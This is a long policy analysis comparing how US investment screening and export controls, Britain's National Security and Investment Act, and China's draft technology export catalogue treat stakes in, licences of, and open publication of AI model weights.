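Suppose a foreign fund buys 3% of an American developer and gains the right to send an observer to its board. The developer has a closed model above the 2025 threshold, and the fund does not come from one of the exempt allies. This is close to an example in the CFIUS rules, in which a foreign company takes 4% of a maker of critical technology with the same right. CFIUS can review that deal. The answer for the AI developer depends on when the fund signs:

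| Date of signing | Do the weights make the developer a critical technology business? | Must the parties file because of the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | No | No |
| July 2025 | Yes, under ECCN 4E091 | Yes, on paper |
| 20 June 2026, if the developer is Anthropic | Yes, under ECCN 4E091 and arguably the letter | Yes, on paper |
| December 2026 | No | No |

CFIUS may still have authority to review the December 2026 deal because of personal data. The rules cover businesses that hold certain kinds of data, including health data, on more than a million people. A company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, many of whom ask about their illnesses, probably qualifies. The fund could then close the deal without telling anyone, and CFIUS would have to find it on its own. A developer that sells only to other businesses might hold too little personal data to qualify, and if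 it had no other critical technology, CFIUS could not review the stake.

The risk to the weights here is modest. An observer sees board papers, which may describe security weaknesses or unreleased models, but does not receive the weights themselves. CFIUS could address most of the risk by having the observer excluded from discussions of those subjects. If the deal also gave the fund a veto over licensing contracts, the fund might have control, and CFIUS could then review the deal regardless of any list.

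### An exclusive licence with no shares

CFIUS cannot review a deal in which a foreign firm buys no shares but pays for an exclusive licence and receives a full copy of the weights. Its rules apply to mergers, acquisitions, joint ventures, investments and some long leases. It could not have reviewed such a deal while weights were on the control list either, because a critical technology business does not sell any part of itself by granting a licence.

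In examples given by the Treasury Department, CFIUS cannot review a deal in which a foreign company licenses an American manufacturer's technology to build armoured personnel carriers itself, or one in which it buys a company's proprietary software outright but nothing else. If the software buyer also takes the customer lists, trademarks and domain names, CFIUS can review the deal because the buyer has acquired a business. Weights resemble the software in this example, so a foreign firm could apparently buy all rights to a model without a CFIUS review.

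CFIUS's authority over a licence is less clear when staff move too. In 2024 Microsoft licensed the models of the American start-up Inflection and hired most of its employees, without buying the company. If a foreign firm did the same, CFIUS could argue that the people and the technology together made up a business. It can also review arrangements designed to evade the law. Neither basis for review applies to a licence that is negotiated for ordinary commercial reasons and involves no transfer of staff.

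Since the repeal of ECCN 4E091, the control list has not required an export licence for the transfer either. The firm can therefore receive a complete copy of the weights without any routine check, even though the fund, which receives no copy, may face a review.

### The clause that Congress dropped

Congress considered closing this gap. The bill that became FIRRMA, as Senator John Cornyn introduced it in November 2017, would have let CFIUS review arrangements in which an American critical technology company contributed both intellectual property and associated support to a foreign person. Joint ventures were the main target, but the clause covered any arrangement except an ordinary customer relationship. The bill would also have let CFIUS treat some emerging technologies as critical before they appeared on any export list.

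Cornyn and his supporters argued that Chinese companies were using joint ventures to obtain know-how they could not get by buying American firms. IBM led the opposition, together with industry groups such as the Information Technology Industry Council. They objected that CFIUS would have to vet large numbers of routine licences, that export controls already covered sensitive technology, and that foreign competitors would win the business if only American companies faced the delay. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told Congress that it made more sense to control a dangerous technology by name, whatever the form of the deal.

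Congress largely accepted this. It removed the clause from FIRRMA and passed both FIRRMA and the Export Control Reform Act in a defence law that President Trump signed on 13 August 2018. In exchange for the clause's removal, section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act created a process for bringing new technologies under export control. The section also let BIS ask who owned the foreign partners when a joint venture applied for a licence. CFIUS kept its power over joint ventures to which an American company contributes a whole business that a foreign partner could control.

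Wolf's argument was good in principle. A technology is just as dangerous when the recipient holds no shares in the company supplying it, and export officials know more about technology than a committee set up to review takeovers. But the arrangement only works for technologies that BIS lists. BIS named AI as a candidate in November 2018, listed model weights more than six years later, and never enforced the listing.

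The dropped clause would have applied to the exclusive licence only if the developer had also sent engineers to install the model or help adapt it. It would not have applied to a foreign firm competent enough to use the file without help, which is likely to be the more worrying kind of recipient. But the exemption for ordinary customers might have spared the bank in Brazil.

### What the figures for 2025 show

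CFIUS handled 347 filings in 2025, of which 207 were notices and 140 declarations. After leaving out the days lost to funding gaps, it cleared 67% of deals within the 30-day assessment or the first 45-day review. The notices produced the following results, by Kirkland & Ellis' count:

| Outcome | Notices |
|---|---|
| Went to an investigation | 114 |
| Withdrawn and filed again | 51 |
| Cleared with conditions | 15 |
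| Withdrawn, deal abandoned | 10 |
| Prohibited by the president | 2 |

These categories overlap, and a deal that was withdrawn and refiled counts more than once. Seven of the ten abandoned deals failed because CFIUS found no adequate conditions or the parties rejected those it proposed. The other three failed for commercial reasons.

CFIUS reviewed 166 deals involving critical technology companies. The leading buyers came from Japan, France, Israel, Germany and the United Kingdom. Chinese buyers accounted for only eight of these deals, although they filed 33 notices in total, more than buyers from any other country. Chinese companies may have mostly stopped trying to buy American technology firms, or they may be looking for ways to get the technology without buying the firm.

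CFIUS's public figures contain almost no information about model weights. CFIUS sorts target companies by broad industry, and the largest group of critical technology deals was in professional, scientific and technical services, which could include an AI laboratory or an engineering consultancy. The figures do not show how many targets trained AI models, whether ECCN 4E091 led anyone to file, or whether any of the conditions concerned copies of a model. They exclude licences because those are outside CFIUS's jurisdiction. CFIUS found two cases in which parties had not made a mandatory filing, but the public report does not give the technology involved or any penalty.

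### American money in Chinese AI companies

The United States also screens outbound investment. Since 2 January 2025 the Treasury has banned some American investments in Chinese companies that work on AI, chips and quantum technology, and required notice of others. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) quotes the Treasury as aiming to cover investments likely to convey "both capital and intangible benefits", such as advice, contacts and help with recruitment.

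The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) restricts investment in Chinese AI companies based partly on how many operations are used to train their models. Americans may not invest in a Chinese company that develops a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences. For other models trained with more than 10²³ operations, the investor must notify the Treasury. The rule also covers models of any size if they are for certain uses, and it bans the investment if the use is military.

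These thresholds are far below the 10²⁶ operations in BIS's rule on weights. A model with 100 billion active parameters passes 10²³ operations after about 170 billion training tokens and 10²⁵ after about 17 trillion, so an investment in almost any serious Chinese developer of language models would now involve a model above the upper threshold.

The rule covers share purchases, some loans, new operations in China and joint ventures. An American developer that set up a joint venture with a Chinese partner to train models would therefore need to check the thresholds, even if it contributed weights rather than cash. A venture that only ran a finished model might not be covered, because the rule applies to companies that develop AI systems. A simple licence to a Chinese company is not an investment. When the Treasury first outlined the programme in August 2023, it said it did not intend to cover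 licences of intellectual property.

Congress gave the programme a statutory basis with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025. The programme had previously rested on an executive order and emergency powers. According to the law firm Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*, the Act adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the technologies covered, and Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro to the countries. Existing sanctions already keep most American investors out of those countries. The Act also requires the Treasury to look for unreported deals. Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) notes that the Act largely keeps the existing exceptions and penalties.

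The Treasury's proposed rules under the Act, published on 22 October 2026, go much further on AI. As WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains, they would ban investment in any covered company that develops a "super intelligence system", the administration's term for an AI system. The thresholds would disappear:

| What the Chinese company develops | Rule in force | Proposed rule |
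|---|---|---|
| A small model for shops, 10²² operations | No restriction | Ban |
| A general model, 10²⁴ operations | Notice | Ban |
| A leading model, 5 × 10²⁵ operations | Ban | Ban |
| A military model of any size | Ban | Ban |

Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) attributes the change to rapid progress, which has made it impossible to identify advanced models by a single number. BIS had the same difficulty with weights. Within a month of each other, the Treasury proposed to cover every AI system and BIS repealed its only control list entry for models. A flat ban is easier to defend for investment than for weights, because the investment ban applies to a few countries and Americans can invest elsewhere. The same approach to weights would cover every small closed model that a company wants to share with a foreign customer.

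The proposal also deals with companies that move abroad. Rhodium Group suspects that the Treasury was thinking of Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that relocated to Singapore and took money from the American investor Benchmark. The new rules would take into account where a company's main activities are and who can direct its management, by contract as well as through shares.

The US Treasury's proposed restrictions would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases, according to Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*. They also seem unlikely to cover licences. Liu (2026), in *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions*, reports that the proposal would not restrict drug companies' licensing deals with China, though it would ban a wide range of biotechnology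 investments.

Public comments are due by 7 December 2026, and the Act requires final rules by 13 March 2027. The law firm Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026) confirms that the existing rules apply until then and that the new ones will not be retroactive.

The outbound investment programme received about 100 notifications in roughly 21 months, according to the Treasury Department's proposed *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). The Treasury imposed its first penalty under the programme in October 2026, fining the American firm Amidi $200,000 for failing to report a $92,478 investment in the Chinese AI company Noematrix. The low number of notifications is hard to interpret, because the rules may have deterred investors or investors may have failed to report.

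Even strict outbound rules affect weights only indirectly. They make it harder for a Chinese developer to pay for its own training, but they do not restrict an American company from sending it a finished model for a fee. The Treasury may be able to change that without a new law, since Steptoe read the COINS Act as allowing the Treasury to add types of transaction. It could then require notice when closed weights are licensed to Chinese companies, but not when they are licensed to a bank in Brazil or any other recipient without ties to a country of concern.

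## British and Chinese laws that screen licences and sales of technology

A foreign firm can take an exclusive licence to an American model, with a full copy of its weights, and avoid both CFIUS and the export control list. Ministers could review the same deal if the developer were British. A Chinese developer would have to register the deal before sending the weights if the model were on the government's new draft list. Both countries' laws cover the technology itself, so a buyer cannot avoid review by taking no shares.

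### Information as an asset

The National Security and Investment Act 2021, in force since January 2022, lets British ministers review acquisitions of companies and "qualifying assets". These assets include land, movable objects, and ideas, information or techniques that have economic value. The Act gives trade secrets, databases, source code, algorithms and software as examples. It doesn't mention model weights, but weights that cost hundreds of millions of pounds to produce are clearly information with economic value. The definition doesn't depend on whether the developer has copyright in them.

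A buyer gains control of an asset by acquiring a right that lets it use the asset, use it more than before, or direct how others use it. An ordinary non-exclusive licence is enough. Read literally, the wording might even cover a company's paid chatbot account, which gives it a right to use a model. The Act exempts most purchases by consumers but not those by businesses, so a great many routine software contracts stay out of the system only because ministers choose not to intervene. Ministers have published a policy stating that they expect to intervene in asset deals rarely.

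The Act has no minimum price and applies to buyers of any nationality, including British ones. It also covers assets abroad if someone uses them in connection with activities in the United Kingdom or to supply customers there. If an American developer has British customers, its licence to a company in Abu Dhabi might therefore fall under the Act, although ministers would struggle to enforce an order against either party.

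### The Manchester licence

On 20 July 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, then business secretary, used the Act to block a deal for the first time. The University of Manchester had planned to license its SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7 vision sensors to a Chinese company, Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, which wanted to develop, make and sell products based on the design. Each pixel in these sensors has its own small processor, so a camera can track an object without sending every picture to a separate computer. This is useful in both factory robots and drones.

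The company was not buying shares, premises or a business, so CFIUS could not have reviewed a comparable licence in the United States. Kwarteng prohibited the deal because the technology could help build defence or technological capabilities that might threaten British security. The published notice does not set out the evidence, so outsiders cannot judge how large the risk was or whether conditions on the licence would have dealt with it.

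The case for reviewing a licence in advance is stronger for weights than for sensors, because a company with a licensed copy of a model needs only a server to run it. The Chinese company would still have had to turn the sensor design into chips and the chips into products, probably with some help from the inventors, and Britain could have cut off that help later.

### Which AI deals must reach ministers

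Britain requires notice of some company deals in 17 sensitive areas of the economy, including AI. A buyer must notify the government and wait for approval before raising its shares or votes in such a company above 25%, 50% or 75%, or gaining enough votes to pass or block any class of company resolution. A deal completed without approval is legally void. The buyer can also be fined up to 5% of its worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher, and individuals can go to prison for up to five years.

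The AI area in the 2021 regulations covers only companies that develop AI for identifying or tracking objects, people or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. A company whose model finds flaws in web browsers would probably be covered, but one whose model drafts contracts might not be, unless its work fell into another of the 17 areas. In July 2025 ministers consulted on revising these definitions.

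Parties to an asset deal, including a licence of model weights, don't have to notify the government. They can do so voluntarily, and many would, because clearance protects them from a later review. Otherwise ministers can call in the deal for review up to five years after it happens, provided that they act within six months of learning about it. That usually leaves enough time to undo a deal for a company or physical asset. In 2024 the High Court upheld an order that had forced the investment firm LetterOne to sell a British broadband company it already owned, whose network was still in place. Model weights are harder to recover, because if ministers order a licensee to delete its copy, they have to rely on the licensee's word that it has done so.

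The review is also slow compared with the pace of AI development. After a voluntary notification, ministers have 30 working days to decide whether to call the deal in, then another 30 to assess it, which they can extend by 45. The whole process can therefore take up to 105 working days, or nearly five months. Openly published models currently lag closed ones by so little that a free equivalent could appear before ministers decide. The delay does little harm to security, since the buyer gets nothing in the meantime, but it could destroy most of the licence's value to a legitimate licensee.

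Parliament could close the notification gap by requiring advance notice of licences for the most capable closed weights. It would have to define which weights qualify, a problem that BIS struggled with and the Chinese government took up in October 2026.

### China's draft list and the duty already in force

China has long treated licences as exports of technology. According to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*, the country's regulations cover patent assignments and licences, transfers of technical secrets, technical services, and other transfers abroad through trade, investment or cooperation. A government catalogue lists the technologies that companies may not export and those they may export only with approval. The July 2025 revision added several technologies for making lithium-ion batteries, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown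 University.

In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added personalised recommendation algorithms to the catalogue's restricted list. From then on, ByteDance needed the Chinese government's approval to include TikTok's algorithm in a sale.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries jointly proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI (Ministry of Commerce, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). Stan (2026) reports in *China proposes export controls on its advanced AI models and chip designs* that these include model weights. The public had until 15 November to comment, and there was no sign of a final text by early December, so the proposed bans and licence requirements are not yet in force.

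In answers published the same day by Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, the ministry's spokesperson said the draft would ban exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict exports of the other 26. It would ban exports of AI that generates and mutates malicious code, but only restrict exports of AI that helps people find software flaws. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) adds that the ministries would ban exports of the core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive state data, and of agents that serve national defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

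The same announcement created a registration duty, which took effect immediately and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. Anyone exporting a technology on the draft list must first register if the deal involves:

- transferring ownership of the technology abroad
- licensing technology in China for use abroad
- a change that makes a foreign party the owner or actual controller of technology in China
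- any other case in which the ministry expressly asks for registration.

The exporter has to name the recipient and its country, describe the technology and its intended use, and estimate the price. It must decide for itself whether its technology is on the list. It must also register deals that were under way but not complete on 16 October.

The announcement describes no approval step, so a developer can apparently register a licence and go ahead without permission. But Chinese officials learn about the deal before the transfer, while Britain has no guarantee of advance notice when a company licenses an asset. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports, citing a social media account affiliated with state television, that by 22 October two developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered to release models openly and license them for use overseas.

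The change-of-control trigger applies even if the weights stay on a server in Hangzhou, so one list covers the sale of the company and the sale or licensing of its technology. Kevin Wolf recommended a similar approach to the US Congress during the debate over FIRRMA.

### Three tests for a large model

Under China's draft, a large model would be restricted if its training took 10²⁶ operations, it had 2 trillion parameters, or it ranked among the top ten in the world. BIS chose the same operations threshold in January 2025 and formally abandoned it five weeks after China published the draft.

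For now, few Chinese models are likely to meet the operations test. DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses 49 billion active parameters, so by the usual formula it would need about 340 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, several times what developers normally use.

The parameter test would catch more. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) put the 2-trillion figure at the top of its report on the draft. Huxiu's *8万亿，梁文锋也开始卷“超大”* (2026), a Chinese business article from the month before, gives sizes for several models, some of them still plans:

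| Model | Total parameters | Meets the 2-trillion test? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | No |
| DeepSeek's model in training | About 2 trillion | Borderline |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Yes, but already published |
| Alibaba's next generation | 5 to 10 trillion | Yes |
| ByteDance's model in training | Up to 10 trillion | Yes |

DeepSeek plans to build a model with 8 trillion parameters after its current project. If that model used 3% of its parameters for each token, as V4-Pro does, training it on about 69 trillion tokens would take 10²⁶ operations. A training run of that size is quite possible, so the operations test could begin to matter, though mostly for models that the parameter test already covers.

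Officials can check the number of parameters from the file itself, but they have to rely on the developer's records for the number of training operations. Quantising a model makes the file smaller without changing the number of parameters. But parameter count is an even worse guide to ability than training operations. A developer could build a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, train it for longer, and lose little ability. A small model distilled from a restricted one could also fall below both thresholds.

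The ranking test might catch such a model. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) treats top-ranked models as a main target of the draft. Ranking solves the problem BIS had with its fixed threshold, because a model drops out of the top ten as better ones appear, so officials don't need to revise a number.

A developer's legal duties also depend on its competitors. Suppose a Chinese model with 1.5 trillion parameters is ninth in the world in March, then falls to eleventh in April when two American companies release better models. A licence to a foreign customer would have needed approval in March but needs none in May, although the weights are the same. Conversely, when Washington forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, every model below them would have moved up two places in a ranking of available models.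 A Chinese developer in twelfth place would have become subject to Chinese export control because of an American order.

A deal can take months to complete, so the rules would need to specify which date's ranking applies. They would also need to set out whether five versions of one model take up five places. Developers could influence the ranking by withholding a model from tests. The most serious gap is that private models have no public rank, so officials would have to test them to rank them. An unreleased model may be worth more to a foreign buyer than any on the public list.

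A model's rank is also a poor guide to whether a buyer could get an equivalent elsewhere. If the ten best models are all closed, a foreign company that cannot license the tenth cannot download any of the other nine either. BIS's exemption had faults, but it did compare models with the best one that anyone could download.

### Copies abroad and requests from abroad

The Chinese draft distinguishes possession from access more explicitly than any American rule now in force. In answers that Xinhua published, the ministry's spokesperson said the central question is whether restricted technology moves out of China. Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad counts as moving it, so the developer would need a licence. The technology stays in China if foreign customers only send requests to the model through an app, a website or their own software. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter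 grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the draft the same way. The US Commerce Department took the opposite view of access in its June order against Anthropic.

The spokesperson also excluded lightweight versions of a restricted model that run locally on users' devices. This exclusion fits the principle poorly, because a phone that runs a model offline has the weights on it, and its user therefore possesses them by any ordinary definition. The exclusion is probably harmless if the small version is much weaker than the original, but it could exempt dangerous models if developers become good at putting a large model's more dangerous skills into a small one.

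Because the draft would not control access to models, it would not control distillation either. American companies could still distil Chinese models from any paid account, despite the commerce ministry's complaints about these companies.

Developers would get an "automatic licence" for some exports of restricted technology, which the ministry says can basically go ahead as soon as the exporter reports them. These exports include releasing AI technology as open source, supplying data centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad, having chips made abroad, doing joint research that uses foreign resources, and working on international standards. A developer that put a restricted model on its own cloud service abroad could also qualify, because the risk there is relatively easy to control. The 2025 US rule treated American developers' own secure servers abroad similarly.

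The ministry also promises easier treatment for technology exports that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization need for joint projects. China sponsors the organization and presents it as a way to help developing countries. Depending on who joins, its membership could work like the list of favoured countries in the US rule, so that a hospital in Laos could obtain Chinese technology more easily than one in Switzerland.

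The table compares how British and Chinese law would treat five deals involving a leading closed model in December 2026. It assumes that the developer is local, the other party is foreign and the model meets one of the Chinese tests.

| Deal | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase of the whole developer | CFIUS can review it | Buyer must notify if the developer works in a listed area; otherwise ministers can call it in | Registration now |
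| 3% stake with a board observer | CFIUS can review it only on grounds other than the weights | Usually outside the Act | No registration unless the ministry asks |
| Exclusive licence with a copy of the weights | No routine check | Ministers can call it in | Registration now; licence under the draft |
| Developer's own servers abroad | No routine check | Usually nothing to review | Automatic licence possible under the draft |
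| Customer who only sends requests | No routine check | Ministers unlikely to intervene | No registration or licence |

### Meta and Manus

China has also used an investment review to stop a sale. Manus, a start-up that moved from China to Singapore, makes an AI agent for tasks such as research and data analysis. At the end of December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying the company, reportedly for more than $2 billion. In January 2026, the Chinese commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with the rules on export control, technology exports and outbound investment.

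The April 2026 order rested on none of these. The office in China's economic planning agency that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase and told the parties to unwind it. Such reviews normally concern foreign investment in China, and Manus had its headquarters in Singapore. Beijing evidently cared more about where the founders had built the technology than about where the company was registered. The US Treasury used much the same reasoning in its October proposal on outbound investment.

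In the Manus deal, Meta was mainly buying a product, its users and a team that knew how to make agents work, rather than frontier weights. One of Manus's founders said in 2025 that the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude and on fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Requiring an export licence for weights would have given Beijing little control over such a deal, which may help explain why it used investment review and why the October draft covers agents as well as models.

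The order also came nearly four months after Meta announced the purchase. Returning the shares and money would not erase what the engineers have learned from each other's code.

Beijing's later measures apply at an earlier stage of such a deal. *China’s Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026*, a review by the law firm Zhong Lun, describes new State Council provisions on outbound investment that took effect on 1 July. Article 13 applies the technology export rules to transfers made as part of an investment abroad, including licences, technical services, and technology that an investor contributes in exchange for shares. Article 15 sets up a security review for outbound investments that involve sensitive technology. If an investor breaches the review rules, Article 28 lets authorities order it to stop, make it dispose of shares or assets within a set time, and fine it.

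If the founders of a company like Manus now transferred their agent's technology to a new parent company in Singapore, they would need to check these rules at that point, long before an American buyer appeared. They would also have to register the transfer if the technology were on the October list.

### Safety, competition and bargaining

The commerce ministry presents the October draft as a routine update to a catalogue it has revised repeatedly since 2001, and says the draft targets no country. The draft's stated aims are to prevent dangerous technology from spreading, keep AI under human control and protect normal international cooperation. The ministry warns that criminals or hostile groups could use malicious code written by AI to attack infrastructure, defence systems and government networks.

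TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) relayed a July Financial Times report that the ministry was consulting leading AI and chip companies on tighter controls. According to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, two people involved said the talks concerned how to prevent the West from acquiring China's advanced technologies and star start-ups. The ministry discussed limiting foreign downloads of model weights with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai).

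Some outsiders see the draft mainly as a move in the trade dispute with Washington. The draft appeared soon after President Xi visited the United States and the two governments agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods and start talks on AI. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) reports that Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, thinks the move shows how fragile the truce is and that the United States may soon retaliate. Leonhard Xu of the Berlin consultancy Sinolytics is calmer and notes that export control usually does not mean an export ban.

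The draft supports more than one of these readings. The proposed ban on exporting malicious-code generators fits the safety explanation well, but the ranking test fits it less well, because a model can be among the world's ten best at mathematics or translation without being especially dangerous, while a lower-ranked model may be very good at hacking. A government that wanted to protect a commercial lead would choose a test like this. State media are fairly open about that aim, and Global Times cites analysts who want to prevent an outflow of core technologies.

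The draft looks like a compromise that protects Chinese companies' foreign sales while giving officials a say over exclusive licences and takeovers. It offers too many automatic licences for its only aim to be keeping technology in China. In July officials were discussing limits on foreign downloads, but by October they proposed to approve open releases almost automatically. Chinese companies win foreign customers with cheap and open models, and the ministry says it listened to the main companies before publishing the draft. How restrictive the rules are will depend on how often officials refuse ordinary licences, which they cannot do until the catalogue is final.

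### Founders and investors

For founders, the procedure may matter as much as the chance of a refusal. Under China's existing rules for restricted technologies, an exporter must obtain a letter of intent before it begins substantive negotiations with a foreign party. Officials have 30 working days to decide on the application. After signing a contract, the exporter also needs a licence, which can take another 15 working days. A foreign buyer used to bidding quickly against others would have to wait about six weeks before it could bargain seriously.

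Ting Peng, a trade lawyer cited by China Money Network, expects the registration duty to affect cross-border investments and company deals as well as conventional technology transfers. The duty could lower valuations considerably. Suppose an investor hopes to sell a start-up to an American company for $2 billion, but thinks there is a one in four chance that Beijing will block the sale, leaving a Chinese buyer who would pay $1.2 billion. The expected price is then $1.8 billion, a tenth lower. An order to unwind a completed deal would do more damage than blocking it beforehand, because the start-up would have lost months of work and perhaps some of its staff.

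The largest developers can manage without foreign buyers. Huxiu reported that DeepSeek raised about $7.4 billion in June 2026, was finalising a second round of similar size in September, and was preparing to list in Shanghai. A start-up of thirty people has fewer choices. It may be too small to list, and the big Chinese technology companies that might buy it can offer less because they know that foreign rivals face an obstacle.

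A founder could respond by leaving China before writing any code, since the rules apply to technology developed in the country. China would then lose the company, which is the opposite of what the controls are for. If the US Treasury adopts its October proposal, American investors could not fund a company whose main activities were in China, wherever its headquarters were. If the founders later moved those activities abroad, Beijing could treat the move itself as an export.

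## The exemption for published weights

A developer can avoid almost every export rule on model weights by publishing the weights. In the United States, it can publish a leading model without telling the government, and under China's draft it would only have to file a report first. Both exemptions exist for good reasons, but they make strict control of private sales harder to justify.

### Why US export rules stop at publication

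The EAR do not apply to most technology and software that is "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. A journal article, a library book and a file on a public website can all qualify. Requiring people to get permission to publish would raise problems under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech. Requiring a licence to send a file to Iran would also be pointless when anyone there can download it.

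Whether weights count as published depends on the terms of their release, as WilmerHale pointed out when BIS applied the exclusion to them in 2025. Moonshot attached a restrictive licence to Kimi K3, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. If an American developer did the same, a clause requiring large companies to pay for commercial use would probably not affect the exclusion, because anyone could still pass the file on. A clause forbidding redistribution might bring the weights back under the EAR. The rule therefore encourages cautious developers to release models with as few conditions as possible, even though its purpose is to protect national security.

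BIS has made exceptions to this exemption before. Since 2020, it has required a licence to post online a file that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use to make a gun. Some encryption software also stays under the EAR after publication unless its publisher notifies the government. BIS could write a similar exception for weights, if the courts let it.

### What each government exempted

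The AI Diffusion Rule exempted published weights and was also meant to exempt closed models weaker than the best published one. BIS judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open release outweighed the risks, partly because open models were weaker than closed ones. Five days after the rule appeared in the Federal Register, DeepSeek published R1, an open model that came much closer to the frontier than most people expected. Politics probably also influenced the exemption. Just Security connects it with the backlash against SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

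China's Ministry of Commerce treats past and future releases differently. The October draft does not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. A new open release of a listed AI technology would count as an export but qualify for an automatic licence on filing. The ministry's spokesperson also said that the ministries would remove outdated technologies from the list as the field advances. This could have the same effect as BIS's exemption for weaker closed models, depending on how quickly officials update the list.

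| Case | US rule of January 2025 | United States in December 2026 | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model already published | No control | No control | No control |
| New open release of a leading model | No licence or notice | No licence or notice | Automatic licence on filing |
| Copy of a leading closed model for a bank in Brazil | Licence, presumption of denial | No licence under the control list | Licence |
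| Closed model weaker than the best published one | Usually no licence | No licence under the control list | Licence if it meets one of the draft's tests |

Beijing could still restrict the release of weights. In a speech in July, President Xi encouraged open source, then in his next point called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded that the government wanted both and had not decided how to balance them. The October draft favours openness, but officials would learn of each release in advance through the filing. To start refusing releases, they would only have to replace the automatic licence with an ordinary one.

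### Refused one buyer, free to supply all

Suppose BIS had enforced the 2025 rule and refused an American developer a licence to supply the bank in Brazil. The developer could still have put the same file on a public website that afternoon, and both the bank and Chinese military intelligence would have had a copy. Using the earlier figures of a one in ten chance of a leak and a four-month delay for China, supplying the bank would have shortened the delay by 0.4 months on average, while publication would have eliminated it. The rule would therefore have blocked the transfer to the bank but allowed publication, which does ten times as much harm.

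Few developers would publish a model out of spite, because they could then no longer sell licences to it. The gap left by the exemption matters more for companies that earn their money elsewhere, such as Nvidia from chips or Amazon from cloud computing, and for older models whose sales are declining. Refusing a licence reduces what a developer can earn by keeping such a model closed, which makes publishing it a little more attractive.

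An open release also weakens the case for controlling other companies' closed models. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, foreign buyers could download a model that matched Claude Fable 5.1 on general tests. Refusing them Fable 5.1's weights would then have achieved much less. If the United States had been controlling those weights, a Chinese company would have decided when the control lost most of its value.

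How much value it loses depends on the ability in question. In July 2026 the British and American government testing institutes jointly examined Kimi K3's hacking skills (UK AISI / CAISI 2026, a preliminary assessment). According to TechInformed, K3 scored 32% against 24% for GLM-5.2, the earlier Chinese open model. But on 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing. The strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20 tasks. The institutes tested the American closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, which is the right comparison here because a copy of the weights would not include those safeguards.

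K3 was about three months behind on general ability at the time. If officials had exempted closed models from control because K3 roughly matched them on general tests, they would have exempted some models that were much better at hacking than K3. Under an exemption like BIS's, officials therefore need to compare models on the dangerous skill itself.

*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the June order on Anthropic was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. These results show that open models did not yet offer such capabilities, at least for the hardest hacking tasks. Lutnick also lifted the order only after Anthropic had accepted conditions, so the availability of substitutes may have had little to do with how soon it ended.

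### The 2026 dispute over Chinese open models

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable and of having access to US export-controlled Nvidia GB300 chips (The Decoder). Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* on 24 July that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign organisations.

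According to Lawfare, the administration was still considering options in September that included listing Moonshot and issuing an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that sanctions were "on the table".

None of these measures would keep the weights from China, which already has them. They could punish distillation, protect the income of American developers, or keep models with hidden flaws out of American systems. The Entity List is poorly suited to the last two aims. It restricts what others may send to the listed company, so Moonshot would find it harder to buy chips, but an American could still download Kimi. Liability for hosts would affect American users much more. The Commerce Department has separate powers over foreign technology used in the United States, which it used in 2024 to ban antivirus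 software from the Russian company Kaspersky.

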